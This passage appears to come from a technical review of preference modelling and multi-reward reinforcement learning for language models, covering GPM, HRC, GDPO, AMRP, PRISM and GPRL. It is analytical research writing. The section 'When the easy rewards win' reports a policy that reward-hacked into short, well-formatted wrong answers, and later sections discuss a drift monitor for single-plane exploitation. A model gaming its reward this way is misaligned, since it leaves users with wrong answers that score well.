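Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may give higher scores to comprehensive answers that address several sides of a prompt, so longer responses could be a sign of quality. The results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, don't support this for the longest answers. The GPM policy that averaged 3,249 tokens scored 7.54, down from 8.03 before training, while the matching Bradley–Terry policy scored 8.26. Policies trained with GPM scored below those trained with Bradley–Terry in all six comparisons using the 8B preference models, but above them in four of six using the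 2B models.

They also tried dividing the change in log-probability by the length of the response. After one round with the 2B models and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPM and Bradley–Terry had nearly equal length-controlled win rates, at 45.55% and 45.51%. Dividing by length lowered the win rates of both policies. GPM's length-controlled rate had been 55.66% without this change. GPM's answers also didn't get shorter, averaging 2,112 tokens compared with 2,102 for ordinary GPO.

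### HRC and a changing objective

Huang and colleagues pair HRC with Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), a version of SPPO in which the preference model changes between rounds. In round t, the score is

$$s_t = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\, s_{\text{ranking}} + \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\Big)\, s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

Huang and colleagues want the policy to learn general quality first and subtler trade-offs later. With their default of λ = 1, the ranking part has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in the first three rounds, and the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. Training ends after the third round, so the cyclic part never reaches half its normal weight. As the number of rounds grows, both weights approach 1, and Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy converges to the Nash policy of the full HRC model.

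They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with five responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the AlpacaEval responses, so those win rates aren't comparable with the ones in the previous table. Arena-Hard scores are raw win rates.

| Preference model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 33.13 | 35.26 | 2,106 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
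| BT, 2B | SPPO | 40.08 | 41.78 | 2,049 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
| GPM, 2B | SPPO | 40.25 | 43.16 | 2,168 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| HRC, 2B | SPPO | 43.00 | 46.99 | 2,191 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
| HRC, 2B | DSPPO | 44.75 | 46.93 | 2,111 | 46.8 | 8.24 |
| BT, 8B | SPPO | 40.56 | 43.97 | 2,165 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| GPM, 8B | SPPO | 41.14 | 45.36 | 2,210 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| HRC, 8B | SPPO | 40.62 | 46.30 | 2,245 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
| HRC, 8B | DSPPO | 41.90 | 44.79 | 2,171 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

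HRC with DSPPO has the highest length-controlled rate for both sizes of preference model. Its lead over Bradley–Terry is more convincing with the 2B models, at 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 on Arena-Hard. With the 8B models, the AlpacaEval lead is only 1.3 points, and on 805 instructions the standard error of a single win rate can be as high as 1.8 points. GPM also does better here than in the earlier tests, with a higher length-controlled rate than Bradley–Terry in five of six comparisons over the three rounds. GPM's tendency to lead to very long answers may therefore depend partly on the policy and training setup.

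The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain HRC's lead. For the 8B preference models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini ranked Bradley–Terry, GPM and HRC with DSPPO in the same order as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 response pairs. Huang and colleagues also used their 2B preference models to train a stronger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it. Its length-controlled rate rose from 38.38% to 48.79% with Bradley–Terry and SPPO, and to 52.20% with HRC and DSPPO.

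It is much less clear that the cyclic part is responsible. With the 8B model, HRC with SPPO gives the cyclic part its full weight in every round and scores 40.62%, practically the same as Bradley–Terry. The score rises as λ goes from 0 to 1, which reduces the influence of the cyclic part. Negative values of λ, which emphasize the cyclic part first, do worse, with 38.66% for λ = −1. These results fit the theory that a policy should learn the ranking first, but they also fit the simpler explanation that most of the benefit comes from the ranking part. The tests of λ don't include a run that keeps the reward at its increased weight and sets the cyclic weight to zero in every round, which would help separate the two explanations.

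### The argument from social choice

A Nash policy may be a good target even if preferences contain no cycles. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how well different training methods serve users who disagree. They assume each user gets a benefit $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 from each response $x$ and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $b$ means users more reliably choose the response that benefits them more. A method's distortion is the highest possible average benefit divided by the average benefit of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations.

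For Nash policies, the bound follows from an inequality. Let $c = \sigma(b) - \tfrac12$. For any benefits u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(b(u-v)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{b}{4}\,u - c\,v.$$

Now let u be a user's benefit from the Nash policy's response and v the benefit from the best policy's response, and average over users and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side averages at least zero. Hence

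$$\frac{\text{best average benefit}}{\text{Nash policy's average benefit}} \;\le\; \frac{b}{4c} = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

With b = 1, the Nash policy provides at least 92% of the best possible average benefit. The guarantee falls to 39% with b = 5 and to 10% with b = 20. Noisy choices help because their frequencies depend on how much people care. In the earlier Pell Grant example, 80% of users lose one unit of benefit and 20% gain 20. Dividing these benefits by 20 puts them on the right scale. With b = 5, most users in the larger group then choose almost at random, and 55% of all choices favor including the grant. With b = 50, only 26% do, so the Nash policy leaves it out.

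Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this worst case if each user makes only one comparison. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward can have a distortion of about b, which is twice this worst case when b is large. If the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b, and it has no upper limit if the data collector doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. The Nash guarantee stays the same if both players face the same KL limit.

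This is the strongest theoretical reason to learn pairwise preferences accurately, whether or not they form cycles. But it concerns the worst possible population, not a typical one, and assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can reach the exact equilibrium. It doesn't show that three rounds of GPO or DSPPO against an imperfect preference model serve users better than ordinary RLHF.

### Random answers and the choice of alternatives

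When there is a cycle, a Nash policy has to choose its answer at random. A user who asks the same question twice may get A and then B, and whichever response appears, two thirds of people would have preferred another. Language models already vary their answers, and random variation may be harmless for a poem, but it is harder to defend for medical or legal advice, where users expect consistency. This randomness also disappears if the developer has the model always generate the most likely next token, as some applications do to make answers reproducible.

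The Nash policy also depends on which responses are possible. If C weren't an option, it would always answer A, because A beats B. Adding C makes it answer B a third of the time, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Scalar rewards have a similar problem, but duplicates affect the Nash policy less. If the developer adds an exact copy of C to the loop, A and B each keep their third, and the two copies can split C's. A Bradley–Terry fit would put B first, as in the earlier Elo example.

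In practice, the possible responses are limited to those the language model is likely to write. If the reference policy answers C only 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses has a 44% chance of not containing C. When a sample contains A and B but not C, the method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* always answers A, even though most people would prefer C.

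## Training a policy on several rewards at once

A reward model that scores correctness, clarity and safety separately gives each response three numbers, but GRPO needs one. GPM also produces a separate value for each of its planes, and GPO adds these values together. A developer can combine the rewards before computing the policy's update, during that computation, or after training a separate policy for each reward.

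### Four ways to combine rewards

The simplest method is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, with weights fixed throughout training. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that high-variance rewards can dominate the sum. For example, if correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1, then with equal weights correctness can change the sum by six times as much as format can.

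A second method turns some rewards into constraints. Safe RLHF, published in 2024, maximizes a helpfulness reward while keeping the average harm c below a limit d. The policy trains on

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] - \nu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

and the multiplier ν rises while harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any given moment this is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a weight. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, describe constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimize.

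The third method puts the rewards on a common scale within the group before adding them together. The fourth trains a policy for each reward and combines the policies. Rewarded Soups (2023), an early example, averages the parameters of models fine-tuned on different rewards. The developer can then change the trade-off without more training by changing the proportions of the average.

### What separate normalization changes

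Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and each earns 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format.

| Correct, format | Sum | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO uses only the sums, so the correct but badly formatted response gets the same advantage as the two well-formatted wrong ones. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by its group standard deviation before adding the results. The correct response gets 1.73 for correctness and −1 for format, or 0.73 in total. GDPO then rescales these totals across the whole training batch.

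Liu and colleagues regard GRPO's equal advantages as lost information. But if the developer values correctness and format equally, equal advantages are what the developer asked for. Apart from a constant, GDPO's total is

$$\sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation in the group. GDPO is therefore still a weighted sum, with new weights for every group. In the example, correctness has a weight of 2.31 and format a weight of 2, because fewer responses were correct.

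This removes arbitrary differences in scale, but it gives a large weight to any requirement that almost all or almost none of the responses meet. In a group of 16, a binary reward has a weight of 4.13 whether one response earns it or 15 do. A single formatting mistake can then matter as much as a single correct answer.

GDPO also doesn't always distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). In one of the paper's examples, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each reward produces nonzero advantages, but with equal weights they cancel, so every response has a total advantage of zero, as under GRPO.

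*Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization* (Tang, Gaoyang et al., 2026) keeps the rewards separate for longer by computing a GRPO loss for each one and then adding the losses. GRPO clips its loss, so a positive advantage stops raising a response's probability once that probability has grown by a set ratio. Until clipping takes effect, adding the losses gives the same update as adding the advantages. If two rewards disagree about a response whose probability has already passed the limit, only the reward with the negative advantage still affects the update, and it lowers the probability.

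In experiments, GDPO usually beat GRPO by a few points. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of outputs in the correct format, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and no output had the correct format.

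On math, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. After GDPO, it solved 53.1% and exceeded the limit on 0.2% of answers. After GRPO, it solved 50.2% and exceeded the limit on 2.1%. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

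Changing the reward was more effective. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy rose to 57.7% with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, though more answers were too long. This change therefore helped GRPO about as much as switching to GDPO did.

Splitting a reward can also leave a response's total advantage unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) have an agent grade its own performance on several subtasks, then divide the task's reward $R_i$ among the subtasks in proportion to the grades. They subtract each share's group average to get an advantage per subtask. Because the shares add up to $R_i$, the K subtask advantages average $(R_i - \bar R)/K$, which ranks responses in the same order as the undivided reward. The total can change only if the subtasks are weighted unequally.

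Their method still beat GRPO by 11.5 points on simulated science experiments and 9.8 on a navigation game, where performance on the subtasks diverged. On two other tasks, where subtask performance diverged less, the difference between the methods was within noise. The gains may come from applying each subtask's advantage near the step that decided its outcome, which GRPO doesn't do. The method also has the agent reflect on failures and try again, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the reward.

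### When the easy rewards win

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study a failure that can occur even when every reward measures something worthwhile. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 math problems, with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length, so a wrong answer could earn two of the three points. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, and once these dominated, few groups contained a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

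Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps adding the rewards but changes the weights during training:

$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = S_i V_i P_i.$$

$S_i$ is large when a reward's average is below the others, $V_i$ when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ when the reward has stopped improving. Suppose 25% of answers are correct, 95% meet each of the other two requirements, and none of these shares is changing. With the default settings, correctness gets a weight of 2.73 and the other two get 0.14 each. A wrong answer that meets the other two requirements then earns 0.27 points instead of 2.

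The table shows average scores on three math benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.34 | 53.47 | 55.76 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.24 | 66.38 | 65.79 |

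AMRP has the highest accuracy, but its format and length scores are about 25 points lower than those of equal-weight GRPO. This is a different trade-off, which a developer who cares mostly about accuracy could specify directly. The one fixed alternative in the table doubles the weight on accuracy, but it isn't a strong test because a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements still earns as much as a correct answer that meets neither. The main comparisons also omit Liu and colleagues' simple fix of giving the length reward only when the answer is correct.

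The name "aggregation-induced" is also an overstatement. Training with PPO (proximal policy optimization) on the same weighted sum of rewards lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the collapse depends on how GRPO turns the sum into advantages as well as on the sum itself.

The problem may be milder for ordinary preference training. In another test, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the rewards. AMRP improved the average score, also measured with ArmoRM, by only 0.5 to 0.6 points over equal weights. These attributes tend to rise and fall together, so changing their weights has little effect.

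### Combining policies instead of rewards

Under the KL objective, the best policy for reward $r_k$ alone is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. If the weights sum to one, then

$$\prod_k \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}\big)^{w_k} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k\Big).$$

In theory, multiplying the separately optimized policies gives the same result as optimizing one policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Any advantage of combining policies must therefore come from easier training or from being able to change the weights later.

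PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that imitates responses that do badly on any of them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects between them. To choose the next token, PRISM combines their raw scores for each possible token:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

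This only approximates the product of whole-response probabilities, because the model normalizes at every token instead of once per response. With three rewards, PRISM also takes about four times the compute per token, although the four branches can run in parallel.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO on science questions. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 overall, and GDPO was second with 45.0. Most of this lead came from putting answers in the right format. On the harder of the two benchmarks, 81.3% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 27.7% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 33.0% for PRISM and 30.8% for the best competing method.

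The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but this seems to contain an arithmetic error. One average is printed as 58.5, but the mean of its three scores is 47.6. Correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead was 0.6 points.

On a tool-calling benchmark, PRISM reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. Training one shared positive policy instead of one per reward lowered PRISM's accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the negative policy lowered it by 0.6. PRISM also offers more control than the other methods. In each of three tests, raising one reward's weight from 0.25 to 0.55 after training moved the measure for that reward in the intended direction.

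### How GPRL uses GPM's planes

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), by Umer and colleagues, treats GPM's planes as the separate rewards, so nobody has to define attributes. The policy writes a group of G responses, and a frozen GPM gives every pair a score $s_l$ in each plane l. GPRL averages a response's scores against the rest of the group, normalizes each plane separately, and adds the results:

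$$\hat s_l^{(i)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_l(y_i, y_j), \qquad \hat A^{(i)} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\, \frac{\hat s_l^{(i)}}{\mathrm{std}_j\big(\hat s_l^{(j)}\big)}.$$

The formula doesn't need to subtract a mean, because these scores always average to zero. The total replaces GRPO's advantage. This is the same idea as GDPO, without GDPO's final rescaling across the batch. The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ can depend on the prompt, but Umer and colleagues set them all to 1 in their main experiments, which used three planes and eight responses per group.

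Normalizing each plane separately prevents a plane from dominating just because its scores are large. But if the responses' scores differ by 0.4 in one plane and 0.01 in another, both planes get equal influence, even if the second difference is only noise. A response that GPM predicts people would prefer can then get the lower advantage.

With equal weights, replacing two planes with their sum and difference (each divided by √2) changes no prediction, as with the base rewards in reward factorization. So if Umer and colleagues also trained the GPM with equal weights, the data can't determine which set of planes is right. GPRL's advantages would still depend on the choice, because GPRL normalizes each plane separately.

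### The drift monitor and controller

GPRL also watches for signs that the policy is exploiting one plane. At each step t, it calculates each plane's share of the variance in the average scores, $\alpha_l^{(t)}$, and measures how far the shares have moved since the start:

$$D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(t)} \log \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If three planes start with equal shares, D passes the threshold of 0.2 when one plane's share reaches about 64% and the other two split the rest equally. While D is above the threshold, the controller multiplies each plane's weight by $(\alpha_l^{(0)}/\alpha_l^{(t)})^{0.5}$, rescales the multipliers to average 1, and raises the KL coefficient β by 50%. With shares of 70%, 15% and 15%, the first update changes the weights from 1 each to 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22, and β from 0.01 to 0.015. Once D falls below the threshold, the weights and β gradually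 return to their original values.

A shift in variance is an imperfect sign of exploitation. If the policy learned to make every response equally verbose, the variance of a plane that measured verbosity would shrink, and a large enough shift would make the controller increase that plane's weight. Exploitation that affected all the planes equally would not change the shares. This could easily happen with length, which influenced most of ArmoRM's attributes.

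### Does GPRL reject exploitation of a single plane?

Umer and colleagues present a proposition that GPRL's structure discourages exploiting a single plane. They compare a balanced response with one that does better in one plane and worse in all the others. The second response gets the lower advantage if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain.

GPRL rejects an exploit whose losses exceed its gains, but so would any method that uses a weighted sum. Suppose the exploit gains 1.5 in one plane. If it loses 0.8 in each of the other two, its total falls by 0.1 and GPRL rejects it. If it loses only 0.5 in each, its total rises by 0.5 and GPRL rewards it. A multi-attribute scalar reward with the same numbers would give the same results.

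The paper contrasts this with a scalar reward that always favors the exploit, but that result assumes the scalar reward already ranks the exploit higher. GPRL would also favor the exploit if the exploit's total were higher. The advantage GPRL passes to the policy is a single number too, so the proposition doesn't distinguish GPRL from scalar rewards in general.

Normalization limits how much one plane can contribute. In a group of eight, two responses can differ by at most 4 in any plane after normalization. But a gain of 4 in one plane still outweighs losses of 1.9 in each of the other two.

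The experiments also count against the claim that the structure alone is enough. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each pass through the training data, using the 8-billion-parameter GPM.

| Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

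Without the controller, GPRL's win rate rose and then fell by eight points after the second pass, even though GPRL still had three planes and separate normalization. Over-optimized scalar rewards produce the same pattern. With the controller, the win rate was 3.67 points higher after the third pass and 8.65 points higher after the fifth than without it.

Stopping the uncontrolled policy early would have achieved almost as much, since its best result, 55.92%, is within a percentage point of the controlled policy's best. That gap is too small to mean much on this benchmark. But the controller makes the stopping point matter less, which helps a developer who can't tell when a policy has peaked.

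The reason the controller helps is less clear. After the third pass, drift without the controller was only 0.11, below the threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the controller should have acted even less, but the win rate was still 55.62%. Drift may have crossed the threshold briefly, which could have lasting effects. If the controller updates at every training step, eight steps above the threshold raise β to its cap, 20 times its starting value, and β then takes about 300 steps to return. The runs may also have differed by chance, which can't be ruled out because the tables give only one figure per setting. Turning off the controller removes both the reweighting and the stronger KL penalty, so the results don't show which one matters. A policy trained on a scalar reward could also use a stronger KL penalty.

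### Where the gain comes from

All the policies in the next table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three passes, using preference models with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward and training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, GRPO | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| GPM with one plane, GPRL | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| Three planes, shared normalization, controller on | 52.34 | 2,104 |
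| Three planes, separate normalization, controller off | 52.84 | 1,742 |
| Three planes, separate normalization, controller on | 56.51 | 1,600 |

GPRL scored 14.6 points higher than GRPO with a scalar reward, a gap far too large for the choice of test prompts to explain. The other tests are less decisive. On Arena-Hard v2, GPRL won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 500. On MT-Bench, GPRL scored 8.33 out of 10 and GRPO scored 7.69. These comparisons all rely on automated judges and one starting model. Umer and colleagues also trained three other models with GPRL, but didn't run the other methods on them.

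The largest part of the gain seems to come from using a GPM with several planes. The controller can't act with one plane, because that plane always has 100% of the variance and so drift is zero. The fairest comparison is therefore between one plane and three planes with the controller off, a difference of 8.6 points. Separate normalization added about 4 points to the version with the controller on and shortened its answers. The controller also added about 4 points after three passes, and much more after five.

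These contributions don't show that the policy needs to receive the planes separately. Shared normalization divides every plane by the same number, so while the controller is inactive, the total is GPM's average preference score on a different scale. That is one number per response, much like the score GPO uses, and the version with shared normalization still beat the Bradley–Terry reward by 10.4 points. Umer and colleagues don't report results for shared normalization with the controller off, which would be a clearer test.

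The results also don't show that the planes' ability to represent cycles is useful. The experiments lack a multi-attribute scalar model with the same number of outputs, training data and controller, and with separate normalization. If that model also won about 56% of comparisons, several scalar rewards would be enough. If it did clearly worse, GPM's pairwise scores would explain the result. One comparison hints that the gap may be small. For Gemma-2-9B-it, Umer and colleagues cite a published win rate of 72.4% for SimPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, using labels from ArmoRM. GPRL reached 74.3% with the same starting model, but the training data and algorithms differed, so the comparison can't replace the missing control.
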